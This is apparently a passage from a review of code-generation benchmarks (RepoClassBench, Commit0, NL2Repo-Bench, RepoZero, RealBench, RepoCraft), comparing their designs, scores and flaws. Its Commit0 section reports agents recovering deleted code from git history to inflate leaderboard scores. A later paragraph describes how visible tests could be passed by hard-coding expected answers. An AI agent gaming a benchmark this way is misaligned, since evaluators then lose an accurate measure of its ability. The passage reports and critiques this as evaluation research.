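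Rahman and colleagues then read the test suites of some randomly chosen classes. ClassEval's tests mostly compared simple values such as numbers and dictionaries. RealClassEval's tests checked details of types and relied on outside code, such as the numerical library NumPy and an object called MCPContext. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from a different type of task, not just harder problems.

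Their reading of the tests supports that conclusion but weakens the claim that the models lack understanding. A model may understand objects and still not know how a particular project uses MCPContext. To separate these two explanations, the researchers could have asked experienced programmers to write some of the classes from the same skeletons. If the programmers' classes had also failed, a lack of understanding would not be the models' main problem.

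*OpenClassGen* reports a similar score for three other models, which passed 33% of the tests on 300 real classes. This is weak confirmation, because it used the same kind of skeleton and also relied on Pynguin. *OpenClassGen* calls the 33% a "conservative lower bound", partly because the tests reached only 58% of the branches in the original classes. But unreached branches tend to make a score too high, because the tests can't find the bugs in them, while tests that reject correct code make it too low. Nobody can say whether 33% is too high or too low without knowing how often each happens.

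### RepoClassBench: letting the model look things up

Giving the model access to the project shows how much the missing information matters. Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository*, using the RepoClassBench benchmark. It has 130 classes in Java, 97 in Python and 60 in C#, all of which use code from elsewhere in their projects.

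For each task, a program removes a class from its repository, and the model has to recreate it from a description. GPT-4 wrote two descriptions of each class, a detailed one based on the complete code and a sketchy one based on the code without the method bodies. In both cases, its input included the fields and their starting values, which RealClassEval's skeletons leave out when the constructor sets them.

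The benchmark puts the generated class where the original was and runs the project's existing tests that refer to it. Developers wrote these tests to check their software, so the tests are less likely than Pynguin's to require something arbitrary, although they can still depend on internal details. A Python class has 43 relevant tests on average, but a C# class has only 2.3. The Python tests directly cover only about half of a class's methods.

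The table shows the percentage of classes for which GPT-4 passed every relevant test, working from the detailed descriptions.

| What GPT-4 had besides the description | Java | C# | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Compiler errors and test results | 18.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Similar code from the project | 14.2 | 1.7 | 17.0 |
| Similar code, with repeated searches | 54.7 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
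| Similar code, look-up tools, compiler errors and test results | 77.6 | 33.1 | 29.4 |

With the description alone, GPT-4 failed almost every time, even though GPT-4 had written that description from the complete class in response to a separate prompt. In the last row, it had up to five attempts and could look up definitions in the project after each failure. For example, if it had called a method that didn't exist, it could list the available methods and try again. In Java, 13.9% of the classes passed on the first attempt and 54.7% by the second.

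The same tests provided feedback and decided the score, which is a weakness. To check how much this mattered, Deshpande and colleagues gave GPT-4 only compiler errors and stopped as soon as its code compiled. It still completed 65.1% of the Java classes and 31.6% of the C# classes, so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing the test results.

Missing information therefore probably causes many RealClassEval failures too. The size of the effect may differ, though, because RepoClassBench selected classes that depend on their projects, while RealClassEval left out some of the most dependent ones.

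RepoClassBench also suggests a possible reason why similar examples helped so little in RealClassEval. Many classes in a project have close relatives, such as other classes built on the same parent. When Deshpande and colleagues removed these relatives from the Java projects, the score for the method with repeated searches fell from 54.7% to 42.3%. The score for the method with look-up tools fell only from 77.6% to 72.3%, because that method could still find the definitions it needed.

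Even with the tools, GPT-4 failed about two-thirds of the C# and Python classes. These classes are about twice as long as the Java ones, and longer classes also tended to score lower within Java and C#. In a sample of 20 Java and C# failures, reasoning errors caused 50% of the Java failures and 40% of the C# failures when the descriptions were detailed. Ambiguous or incomplete descriptions caused the rest, and they caused 80% of the failures in both languages when the descriptions were sketchy.

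To make memorised code less useful, the benchmark changes the capitalisation of names in older Python projects, so that `encode` becomes `eNcoDe`. It also includes Litestar, a project created after GPT-4's training data ended. With the tools, GPT-4 completed 44.7% of Litestar's classes, compared with 29.4% of Python classes overall. This gives no sign that GPT-4 depends on having seen a project before, though Litestar's smaller classes may explain the higher score.

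*OpenClassGen* compares RepoClassBench's 29% for Python with RealClassEval's 25 to 34% and infers that a good skeleton can provide enough context without access to the repository. The comparison doesn't support this, because RepoClassBench's figure is the share of classes that succeeded, while RealClassEval's is the share of tests passed. The studies also used different classes, tests and generations of models. A fairer comparison is within RepoClassBench, where the same model's score on the same Python classes rose from 1.2% to 29.4% once it had feedback and could look up the project's code.

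## Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench: rebuilding Python libraries

RepoClassBench removes one class from a project and leaves the rest for the model to read. Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench require a coding agent to rewrite nearly all of an existing Python library, a package of code that other programs can use. A coding agent is a model that can edit files, run programs and react to the results over many steps. The library's own tests check whether the new version works.

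*Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts the agent with each library's files in place and lets it see the tests. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) starts the agent with an empty folder and a long document, and keeps the tests hidden.

| | Commit0 | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Libraries | 54, including an easier set of 16 | 104 |
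| Starting point | The library's files, with the code inside functions removed | An empty folder |
| Specification | A document describing the library's interface | A document of about 18,800 tokens |
| Tests | Visible | Hidden |

### How Commit0 empties a library

To prepare a task, Commit0 deletes the body of every public function but keeps the function's name and inputs. It removes private functions altogether. In Python, an underscore at the start of a name marks a function as private, meaning only the library's own code should call it. Suppose a library has a public deposit() and a private helper, _to_cents(). The agent would find an empty deposit() and no _to_cents(). It could write a helper under any name, or do the conversion inside deposit().

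This boundary is reasonable because programs that use a library should rely only on its public functions. But Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, a later benchmark from Meta, point out that developers write tests to maintain one particular codebase, so the tests may depend on private helpers that a correct new version need not have. (This is a different Ding from the one behind NL2Repo-Bench.) If a test calls a private helper named `_to_cents()`, an agent working on Commit0 can read the test and see that it needs that function, but an agent that can't see the tests will know this only if its instructions mention the name.

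### Writing the files in order of their imports

In a whole library, dependencies also run between files. A file that uses code from another file has to import it. Here is an invented library called bank, with the function bodies left out:

```python
# bank/money.py
def to_cents(dollars): ...

# bank/ledger.py
from bank.money import to_cents
class Ledger: ...

# bank/report.py
from bank.ledger import Ledger
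def print_statement(ledger): ...
```

The agent that Zhao and colleagues built for Commit0 works in three stages:

1. **Draft.** The agent sorts the files so that each one comes after the files it imports, then fills them in one by one. For bank, the order is money.py, ledger.py, report.py.
2. **Static analysis.** A program checks the code without running it, looking for problems such as undefined names, and the model corrects them.
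3. **Tests.** The agent runs the library's tests, and the model revises the code in response to the failures.

The sorting in the first stage is called a topological sort. One way to do it is to repeatedly add a file whose imports are all on the list already. This gets stuck if two files import each other. If money.py also imported from ledger.py, neither could go first. The agent then has to break the cycle by ignoring one of the two imports, so it writes one file before the other file it needs.

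Import order does for files what the helpers-first order in ClassEval-TDD does for methods, but Zhao and colleagues found that it didn't help. Filling in the files in random order passed about 22% of the tests, compared with 17% in import order. The difference may be chance, since one library out of 16 going from 0% to 80% would move the average by five points. It would make sense if order didn't matter at all, because the emptied files already contain the names and inputs of the public functions. A model writing ledger.py can see that to_cents() takes an amount in dollars, even if to_cents() hasn't been written yet.

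Feedback had a larger effect. On Commit0-Lite, the 16 easier libraries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 17.8% of the tests after the first stage and 29.3% after the third.

That gain is a net figure, since revising code after a failed test can also break things. Suppose a test of report.py fails because it gives to_cents() the text "5.00" when the function accepts only numbers. The model rewrites to_cents() to accept text, and the test passes. If the new version no longer accepts numbers, every deposit fails. A bad fix can do more damage in a library than in a single-function task, because it can break every file that imports the function, including files the model finished long before.

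### Commit0 scores since 2024

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues concluded that no agent could yet reproduce a whole library. By early 2026, agents could do it for small ones. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on individual libraries, with a limit of 100 steps each. The model passed every test for the cachetools and deprecated libraries, 73.8% for parsel, between 6% and 35% for five others, and none for babel and jinja.

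The step limit probably lowered some of these scores, because six of the ten agents used 99 or 100 steps. A team of agents using the same model took more steps and did better on most of the unfinished libraries, but cost much more. On marshmallow, for instance, the score rose from 23.1% to 43.8% and the cost from $2 to $11. On chardet, though, the team passed 2.4% of the tests, while the single agent had passed 6.4%.

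By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries in the easier set, according to Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They moved their Commit0 results to an appendix because so few tasks with so many perfect scores could hardly distinguish one team of agents from another.

Samway and colleagues' experiments show how much help Commit0 gives agents. They let a lead agent hand work to helpers and varied whether the helpers planned, wrote code or checked it. On ProgramBench, where agents receive only a working program and its documentation, helpers were most useful for planning. On Commit0-Lite, they were most useful for writing code in eight of ten settings, and planning was never clearly best. The researchers suggest that the file layout and empty functions already amount to a plan, and that the visible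 tests leave little to check. This explanation is tentative because they tested only 16 libraries, with one run per setting, but it fits what the benchmark provides.

### Copying the answers from the project's history

Some of the scores in between were too high for another reason. The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard for coding agents, uses Commit0 to measure how well they build software from scratch. In February 2026, *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reported that agents had been able to copy the original code.

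Software projects usually keep their history in a system called git, which stores every earlier version of every file. Commit0 removed the function bodies by adding a new version but left the old ones in the history, so an agent could look up the previous version with a standard command and copy the functions back. Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found this with Hodoscope, a tool that groups similar agent actions and picks out the ones that only certain models take. Hodoscope detected an unusual number of requests for the project's history.

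The fix was to download each project without its history. MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average time rose from about 6 minutes to 23. All the scores on the list are multiples of one sixteenth, so they appear to be based on the number of whole libraries completed. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight libraries to three. The other four models each lost two, including GPT-5.2-Codex, which went from ten to eight.

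Neubig takes the smaller drops as a sign that the other models had also used the history to some degree. A drop of two libraries could be ordinary variation between runs for any one model, but it would be odd for chance to lower all four scores by the same amount. In a later update, *The OpenHands Index* (Michelini and Neubig) describes Claude and GPT models as the strongest on this part of the leaderboard.

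These percentages can't be compared with the 29.3% from 2024, which was a share of tests.

### A document that names every function

NL2Repo-Bench has no emptied files whose history an agent could search. Its hidden tests create a different problem, because they can reach the new code only by name. A test of the bank library might begin with this line:

```python
from bank.ledger import Ledger
```

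If the agent calls its class Account, or puts it in a file called accounts.py, the test fails before it checks anything, so the document has to give every name and location the tests use.

To avoid omissions, the annotators who wrote the documents worked from a list made by a program, which read each library's source code and recorded every class, function and constant, along with its inputs and the file it was in. They then described each item, sometimes by correcting an AI tool's draft. They also added an overview of the library, the outside packages it needs, its folder and file layout, and examples of how to import and use the main functions.

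The document given to the agent in NL2Repo-Bench specifies which files exist, which functions each one contains and what inputs they take. The agent can choose the algorithms and add helpers, but the work is already divided up, much as in ClassEval's skeletons. *NL2Repo-Bench* therefore overstates the agent's freedom when it says that agents must design the architecture themselves, with no scaffolding or function signatures (names and inputs), and presents this as the main difference from Commit0. In one respect, the document prescribes more than Commit0 does, because its inventory is supposed to cover all functions, while Commit0 deletes the private ones and lets the agent replace them as it likes.

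NL2Repo-Bench differs from Commit0 mainly in that the agent has to build the skeleton itself from a very long text, getting hundreds of details right, and can't check the result against the tests.

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, show what can happen when nobody matches the instructions to the tests. They had GPT-5.4 read five small Python libraries and write instruction files for rebuilding them. The model then rebuilt each library using only one of these files. Almost all the rebuilt versions (98%) compiled, but only 13% passed all the original tests and about 36% passed none. Compiling a Python file only checks its syntax, so it doesn't reveal a missing function or a wrong name.

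The study compared 31 combinations of contents, so many of these files left out function descriptions on purpose. But even when the files were supposed to describe the important functions, only 11% of the versions passed every test. A description can be good enough for a person to understand a library and still leave out details that its tests require.

### Looking for faults in the document

To check its tasks, the NL2Repo-Bench team required each original library to pass all of its own tests in the environment where the agents' versions would run. Python experts compared the document with the code, and a program confirmed that the document covered every function. Strong coding agents then tried each task, and a senior engineer checked whether the document or the test environment had caused any of their failures. If a function's description was ambiguous, for example, the team rewrote it.

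This last check is the most useful because it can reveal problems that people who know the library miss. For example, a reader who knows that `total` holds cents may not notice that the document omits this, but the gap becomes obvious when an agent stores dollars and fails.

A check of this kind cannot ensure that all remaining failures are the model's fault, although the team says this one does. The engineer could find only the faults that the trial runs exposed, and the agents in those runs failed most of the tests. If an agent's library crashed as soon as a test imported it, the engineer could not tell from that failure whether the document left out details needed later in the test. Another agent that got past the crash might then fail because of a missing detail.

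### Scores in December 2025

The table shows some of the original results. The percentages are the average share of tests passed, first for libraries grouped by the length of the original code and then for all 104 libraries. The last column counts the libraries that passed every test in a single run.

| Model | Up to 1,500 lines (%) | 1,500 to 4,000 lines (%) | Over 4,000 lines (%) | All libraries (%) | Complete libraries |
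|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 51.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 40.2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (OpenHands) | 55.3 | 43.0 | 21.4 | 39.9 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1 | 41.3 | 16.1 | 37.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.9 | 40.9 | 16.8 | 34.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.1 | 29.1 | 12.9 | 27.6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 22.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.4 | 20.7 | 9.6 | 21.7 | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 34.4 | 15.5 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 2 |
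| Qwen3-Thinking | 25.0 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 13.8 | 1 |

The top result was 40.2%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, although the abstract says even the best agents scored below 40%. The choice of tool made little difference for this model, which scored 39.9% and 39.2% in two others.

Every model did worse on longer libraries. Models rarely completed a library of any length, and the number they completed didn't closely track their average pass rate. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most, with five, although Sonnet 4.5 passed more tests. Kimi K2 completed as many as Sonnet 4.5, although its average pass rate was little more than half as high. With counts this small, one or two lucky runs can change the order.

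The two measures can diverge even further. *CodeTeam* (2026) tested several ways of organising agents on NL2Repo-Bench. The best one passed an average of 48.2% of the tests, more than any agent in the table above, but none of the 520 attempts across all the methods produced a library that passed every test.

### Agents that stopped too soon

GPT-5's score of 21.7% is a poor measure of how well it writes code. In 84.5% of the tasks, it never declared the work finished. It often set up part of the library and then waited for a reply, for instance after asking whether to continue. No reply came, so the tests ran on whatever it had written by then. GPT-5 averaged 78 turns per task, compared with 182 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An automatic reply telling it to continue would have shown how much stopping early lowered its score.

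Qwen3-Thinking never finished 46.2% of the tasks, and in another 49.0% it declared the library complete within 100 turns, which the benchmark counts as stopping early. *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests the model may have concluded from its reasoning that the code worked, without running it. This guess is plausible, but the 100-turn limit is a crude way to recognise overconfidence because a small library may not need 100 turns.

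Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, left only 1.9% of the tasks unfinished and never stopped early. Persistence alone didn't produce good results, though, as Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns, far more than either Claude model, and passed 22.7% of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose steadily as its turn limit increased from 50 to 200 and hardly at all beyond that, so its remaining failures weren't caused by a lack of turns.

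### How one missing import can fail hundreds of tests

*NL2Repo-Bench* names import errors as a large source of failures, without giving a count. They do so much damage because of how Python loads a library. Most libraries contain a file called `__init__.py`, which Python runs whenever a program imports any part of the library. In bank, it might look like this:

```python
# bank/__init__.py
from bank.ledger import Ledger
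from bank.report import print_statement
```

Suppose the agent writes a correct ledger.py. In report.py, it imports a function called format_cents() from money.py, but it named that function format_money() when it wrote money.py. A test of deposit() then fails as follows:

1. The test file asks for Ledger from bank.ledger.
2. Python runs `__init__.py` first, which loads ledger.py without trouble and then starts on report.py.
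3. report.py asks money.py for format_cents(), which doesn't exist, and Python raises an ImportError.
4. The import of bank fails, so the test file never receives Ledger.

The same thing happens to every other test that imports the library. If the library has 300 tests, all 300 fail because of one wrong name in a file that most of them don't need. Correcting the name might raise the score from 0% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues report a case in Commit0 where an import error in portalocker, a file-locking library, made every test fail. Similarly, in compiled languages, one error can stop the whole program from building.

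Both benchmarks use pytest, which imports all the test files before it runs any tests. By default, if one of those files can't be imported, pytest runs no tests. NL2Repo-Bench changes this default so that the tests in the other files still run. This is fairer when the fault is in a part of the library that only a few tests use, but it can't help when `__init__.py` fails, because then no test file can import the library.

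This affects how to read an average, because a library that scores zero may be almost finished, while one that scores 40% may have mistakes everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on jinja, for example, and it seems more likely that the library didn't load than that the model got nothing right.

Import errors are nonetheless fair failures, since a library that doesn't load is useless. Even when the tests are hidden, an agent can easily find these errors by importing its own library once. An agent that leaves one in place has probably not run its finished code, and the researchers saw some models make repeated edits without running anything between them.

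Another kind of failure, a mismatch between the library's interface and the tests, is much harder to avoid when the tests are hidden. Some libraries loaded correctly, but their functions took different inputs from those the tests passed in, or their objects lacked a field the tests read. An agent can't discover this by running its own code, because the code works, so it has only the document to go by.

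The abstract also lists a loss of "global coherence" as a main cause of failure, meaning that agents forgot or contradicted earlier decisions. The format_cents() mistake would be an example. The evidence that this is a general cause is indirect. Models that can take in about a million tokens at once did best, and the researchers suggest that this let them keep the whole project in view. But those models were all from Anthropic or Google and may have done best because they were better at programming. DeepSeek-V3.2, which can take in 128,000 tokens at once, also beat Kimi K2, which can take in more.

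### What visible tests add

NL2Repo-Bench also reports results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with all the tests visible, which makes the benchmark more like Commit0. The table compares the two conditions.

| Length of original | Tests passed, hidden (%) | Tests passed, visible (%) | Complete libraries, hidden | Complete libraries, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 lines (26 libraries) | 51.8 | 73.2 | 1 | 9 |
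| 1,500 to 4,000 lines (46) | 44.5 | 67.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Over 4,000 lines (32) | 25.1 | 35.6 | 1 | 2 |
| All (104) | 40.2 | 59.4 | 3 | 18 |

When the agent could see the tests, it passed about 50% more of them and completed six times as many libraries. As in ClassEval-TDD, the experiment can't separate the benefit of reading the tests from that of running them. Letting the agent only read the tests, or only run them, would have separated the two.

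The result also supports the team's view that missing information isn't the whole problem. The model could look up every name and expected value in the tests, but it still failed 40% of them. In the longest libraries, it failed almost two-thirds. At least for this model, writing a large amount of code that fits together was hard even with the tests available.

When an agent can see the tests that decide its score, as in Commit0, the easiest way to pass them isn't always to write a correct library. If one test deposits 5 and expects a balance of 5, a balance() that always returns 5 will pass. For a library with hundreds of tests, faking all the answers would be more work than writing the code. But an agent with three hard-to-fix failures left might well add a special case for each, and the library would then get a full score.

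ClassEval-TDD avoids this by showing the model one set of tests and scoring it on another, but Commit0 has only one set. Hidden tests can't be gamed in this way, but they make every gap in the document hurt the model's score more, so neither design measures only programming ability.

### How far scores had moved by late 2026

Scores on NL2Repo-Bench rose quickly after its release. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had scored 17.5%. SemiAnalysis lists 35.9% for its successor GLM-5 and 42.7% for GLM-5.1, both released in early 2026. In November, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) listed 75.3% for Claude Opus 5, 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.1% for GPT-5.5 and 33.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score had nearly doubled in a year, so the original finding that agents fail most of the tests no longer holds.

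Complete libraries are still much rarer. Ding and colleagues at Meta reran NL2Repo-Bench without internet access and counted only the libraries that passed every test. They also tested the same models on their own benchmark, E2E-SWE, in which agents build 186 projects in 11 programming languages and a project again counts only if it passes every test.

| Model | NL2Repo-Bench, tests passed (%) | NL2Repo-Bench, complete libraries (%) | E2E-SWE, complete projects (%) |
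|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3 | 22.1 | 67.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 19.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 7.7 | 61.2 |

Opus 5 completed 23 of the 104 libraries in NL2Repo-Bench, compared with five for the best model of 2025. Its completion rate on E2E-SWE was three times as high as on NL2Repo-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was eight times as high. Project size can't explain the difference, because the E2E-SWE projects tend to be larger. Half of the originals in E2E-SWE have more than 7,360 lines of code, while fewer than a third of those in NL2Repo-Bench have more than 4,000.

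The tests are a more likely explanation. For E2E-SWE, engineers and a language model wrote new tests that use only the public parts of each project. They wrote the specification afterwards so that it would cover everything the tests check. When a test depended on a choice that the specification left open, they either specified the choice or made the test accept any reasonable one. NL2Repo-Bench instead uses tests that were written for another purpose, and its document is an attempt to cover what they check.

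Ding and colleagues then used Claude Opus 5 to examine the failures in 744 attempts at their tasks. It attributed at least one failure to the task itself in 3.9% of the attempts. This figure is only a rough guide because Claude Opus 5 was also one of the models being evaluated.

The gap between the benchmarks isn't an exact measure of the faults in NL2Repo-Bench, because E2E-SWE is also easier in two ways. It has a median of 38 tests per project, and fewer tests make a perfect score easier. Its specifications also leave out features that the tests don't cover, so the agents have less to build. Still, most of the libraries that Opus 5 failed to complete on NL2Repo-Bench may have failed by only a few tests, and one unfair test can decide the result in such cases.

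### Do models remember these libraries?

All the libraries in both benchmarks are public, and models have probably read many of them in training. NL2Repo-Bench accepted only projects created or updated in the previous three years, but a library from 2015 still qualifies if it had a recent update. Samway and colleagues suspect that training on these libraries led to the near-perfect scores on Commit0-Lite, though they didn't test this.

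Zhao and colleagues looked for memorised code by comparing ten-token sequences in the models' versions and the originals. This check can catch direct copying, but it will miss cases where a model has memorised how a library works and writes it differently. It can also raise false alarms, since two programmers who fill in the same short function often write nearly the same lines.

Memory may matter more when the tests are hidden. A model that remembers the original library can supply a private name or default value that the document omits, just as GPT-5.2 recalled a Django parameter that its task hadn't clearly specified. An agent could also have found such details by searching for the source code online in the original NL2Repo-Bench runs, which put no limits on the agents' tools and included a web browser. There is no sign that browsing helped, as models that used the browser more tended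 to score slightly lower. Ding and colleagues prevented such searches by running their agents offline.

Familiarity with a library isn't enough to rebuild it. Jinja is one of the most widely used Python libraries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed none of its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 12 of the 16 libraries in Commit0-Lite but only 8 of the 104 in NL2Repo-Bench, although both sets are public. Commit0-Lite is an easier selection of libraries, which accounts for part of the difference. The visible tests probably account for much of the rest, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed six times as many libraries when it could see the tests.

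## RepoZero, RealBench and RepoCraft: three other ways to judge a generated repository

Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench test a new library by calling its functions by name, which fixes part of its design. The alternative is to run the program and check only its output. If a program takes deposits as typed commands and prints a balance, a tester can check the balance without knowing whether the program contains a class named Ledger or a field named total. This leaves the design open, but when the balance is wrong, the test does little to show which method is at fault. It also misses any fault that doesn't affect the output.

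Three benchmarks handle this trade-off differently. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the new program's output with the original's. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) prescribes a design, tests the repository's parts and has people grade the whole. RepoCraft, introduced in *RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the design open and has a language model rewrite the tests to fit whatever the agent built.

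| | RepoZero | RealBench | RepoCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | May 2026 | April 2026 | September 2025 |
| Size | 600 test programs | 61 Python repositories | 6 Python projects, 1,052 test tasks |
| What the model gets | A program that calls the library, with four examples | Requirements and a detailed design | A short description |
| What decides the score | Identical output | Tests of each part, plus grades from people | Rewritten tests from the original project |

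### RepoZero: same input, same output

In 400 of RepoZero's tasks, an agent rewrites Python code in JavaScript. In the other 200, it goes from C or C++ to Rust. Zhang and colleagues chose the original libraries by hand and then automated the rest:

1. A language model writes a short program that calls the library between 1 and 20 times and reads its inputs from the command line.
2. A model proposes 60 sets of inputs for that program.
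3. The original runs on each set 20 times. Sets that cause a crash or give varying output drop out, as happens when a program prints the time.
4. The output of the remaining sets, about 40 per task, becomes the expected answer.

The agent sees the program and four of the input sets with their outputs, but not the library's code. It has to rewrite the program in the new language, along with the library functions that the program calls. It doesn't need the rest of the library, although the paper describes the task as re-implementing an entire repository.

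A task passes only if the output matches character for character on every hidden input. For the Ledger, the test program might be:

```python
ledger = Ledger()
ledger.deposit(int(sys.argv[1]))
print(ledger.balance())
```

The all-dollars Ledger can pass because nothing prints `total`. The mixed-units Ledger prints 0.05 and fails. Even a correct Ledger can fail over number formatting. Given the input 5, the Python original prints 5.0, because division in Python produces a decimal number, while JavaScript prints 5. The agent has to notice the ".0" in the examples and reproduce it.

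Changing the language stops an agent from pasting in the original code. The rules also forbid using outside packages, reading the library's source and calling the original library from the new code. *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild a working program, bans more shortcuts, such as installing the finished tool and passing every command to it. None of these rules stops a model from remembering how a library works and rewriting it in another language.

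The table shows the percentage of tasks passed by some of the models, each in two agent programs, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent.

| Model | To JavaScript, OpenHands | To JavaScript, Mini-SWE | To Rust, OpenHands | To Rust, Mini-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 | 54.7 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| GLM-5 | 27.5 | 45.5 | 23.5 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 43.5 |
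| Ernie 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 20.0 |

GLM-5's score varied by 15 to 18 points depending on the agent program. In OpenHands, some agents even failed the four examples in their prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents losing track of the instructions during long sessions.

When Claude failed a task, it rarely came close to passing. With OpenHands, it apparently got 63.2% of the individual JavaScript inputs right and passed 51.5% of the tasks, so it passed only about a quarter of the inputs in the tasks it failed. The fault in the code may still have been small, since one wrong number format can make every line of output wrong.

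### Asking the original for the answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried a loop of testing and revising. After the first agent finishes a version, a second agent creates five more sets of inputs and runs them through the original library. If the first agent's code produces different output, that agent receives the error and revises the code.

With OpenHands, DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate on the JavaScript tasks rose from 26.1% to 36.2% after one round and 42.9% after two. With Mini-SWE-Agent, it rose from 43.8% to 45.7% and then 52.1%.

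The paper presents this as evidence for the value of self-verification, but the model only has to think of inputs, because the original supplies the right answers. Someone building new software has no original to compare against. The experiment also lacks a control in which the agent gets the same extra rounds with only its four examples. Some agents had failed those examples, so a reminder to run them might have produced part of the gain.

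### RealBench: tests for every part of a given design

RealBench, by contrast, specifies the design in detail. Its 61 repositories appeared on GitHub after December 2024 and average 1,201 lines, with about nine classes, 25 methods and 16 functions outside classes. The model receives written requirements and two diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. One diagram shows the packages and the imports between them. The other lists every class with its fields, its methods and their inputs, and a description of each.

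Li and colleagues argue that developers in industry usually work from a design like this. But here a program extracted the design diagrams from the finished code, and people checked them against the repository. A design written before the code would rarely match it so closely.

People wrote the tests, with some help from existing tests and GPT-4o. There are about 50 per repository, and they execute 79.8% of the lines. Like ClassEval's tests, they cover both single methods and sequences of calls. Li and colleagues report the test pass rate and two looser measures:

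- **Completion rate** is the share of the design's classes, methods and functions that the model wrote.
- **Execution pass rate** is the share of them that run without an error.

The mixed-units Ledger would score 100% on both of these because every method exists and runs. It would lose points only on the test pass rate.

The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Each gave one answer per task and could not run its code, so the scores are little evidence of how well current agents perform. The table shows the average test pass rate across the six models, in percent. The models wrote the repository all at once, file by file, or file by file while being shown the already written files that the next one imports.

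| Lines in the original | All at once | File by file | File by file, with imported files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 16.4 | 23.9 | 15.9 |
| Over 2,000 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 11.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models do worse as repositories grow, but size can't be the only factor, because every strategy did better on repositories of 1,000 to 2,000 lines than on those half as long. Each group has only 10 to 20 repositories, so a few unusually hard ones can shift its average.

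The last column is more surprising because showing the model the code its new file depends on lowered the average from 16.3% to 13.7%, even though that code should help it match names and inputs. Li and colleagues blame the longer prompts. They also saw models merge the code they were shown into the new file instead of importing it, which breaks the prescribed structure.

Removing the class diagram cut the file-by-file average from 16% to about 4%. The paper takes this as proof that a detailed design is very important for writing code. However, the tests call methods by name, and the class diagram gave the model most of those names.

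### Who grades the architecture

RealBench's tests can't measure whether a repository as a whole meets the requirements or follows the intended structure, so Li and colleagues added two scores, Requirement@k and Architecture@k, each from 0 to 4. The k presumably stands for the number of repositories generated per task, as in Pass@k, but they generated only one.

An AI tool called DeepWiki describes what the generated repository does and draws a class diagram of it. A person with three years of programming experience corrects the description and diagram to match the code. A second person compares the corrected versions with the benchmark's own requirements and diagram and gives the grades.

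Li and colleagues report very little evidence that this judgement is reliable. They give no figures for how often two graders agree or how many mistakes DeepWiki makes. They also don't report grades for the original repositories, which ought to get a 4.

The published scores offer only indirect, mixed evidence. When models wrote everything at once, the average requirement grade was 2.6 for the smallest repositories and 1.1 for the largest, which fits the test results. But when GPT-4o switched to writing file by file, its grade for the smallest repositories fell from 2.63 to 0.92, while its test pass rate fell only from 24% to 20% and its completion rate rose to 100%. The separate files may not have worked together as a program, which such a grade should detect, or the graders may have been inconsistent. Having a second person grade the same repositories would help show which explanation is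 right.

### RepoCraft: fitting the tests to the code

RepoCraft uses six well-known Python projects: scikit-learn, pandas, sympy, statsmodels, requests and django. The agent gets only a new name and a paraphrased description for each project. For example, requests becomes HttpEasy, a simple library for sending web requests. The original projects range from 2,793 to 218,924 lines of code.

Luo and colleagues took 1,052 test tasks from the projects' own test suites and left out trivial ones, such as checks of version numbers. Each task has a description of the algorithm it tests. Since the agent chose its own names, the original tests can't run as they are. Instead, a judge model, o3-mini, handles each task in three steps:

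1. It searches the generated repository for a function or class that might implement the algorithm.
2. It votes five times on whether the candidate really does, and the majority decides. After a "no" it searches again, up to three times in total.
3. It rewrites the original test to match the new names and structure, and the test runs.

The voting rate is the share of tasks that get a "yes" in the second step. The pass rate is the share whose rewritten test passes. For the Ledger, the rewriting might look like this:

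```python
# original test
ledger = Ledger()
ledger.deposit(5)
assert ledger.balance() == 5

# rewritten for the agent's code
account = Account()
account.add_funds(5)
assert account.current_balance() == 5
```

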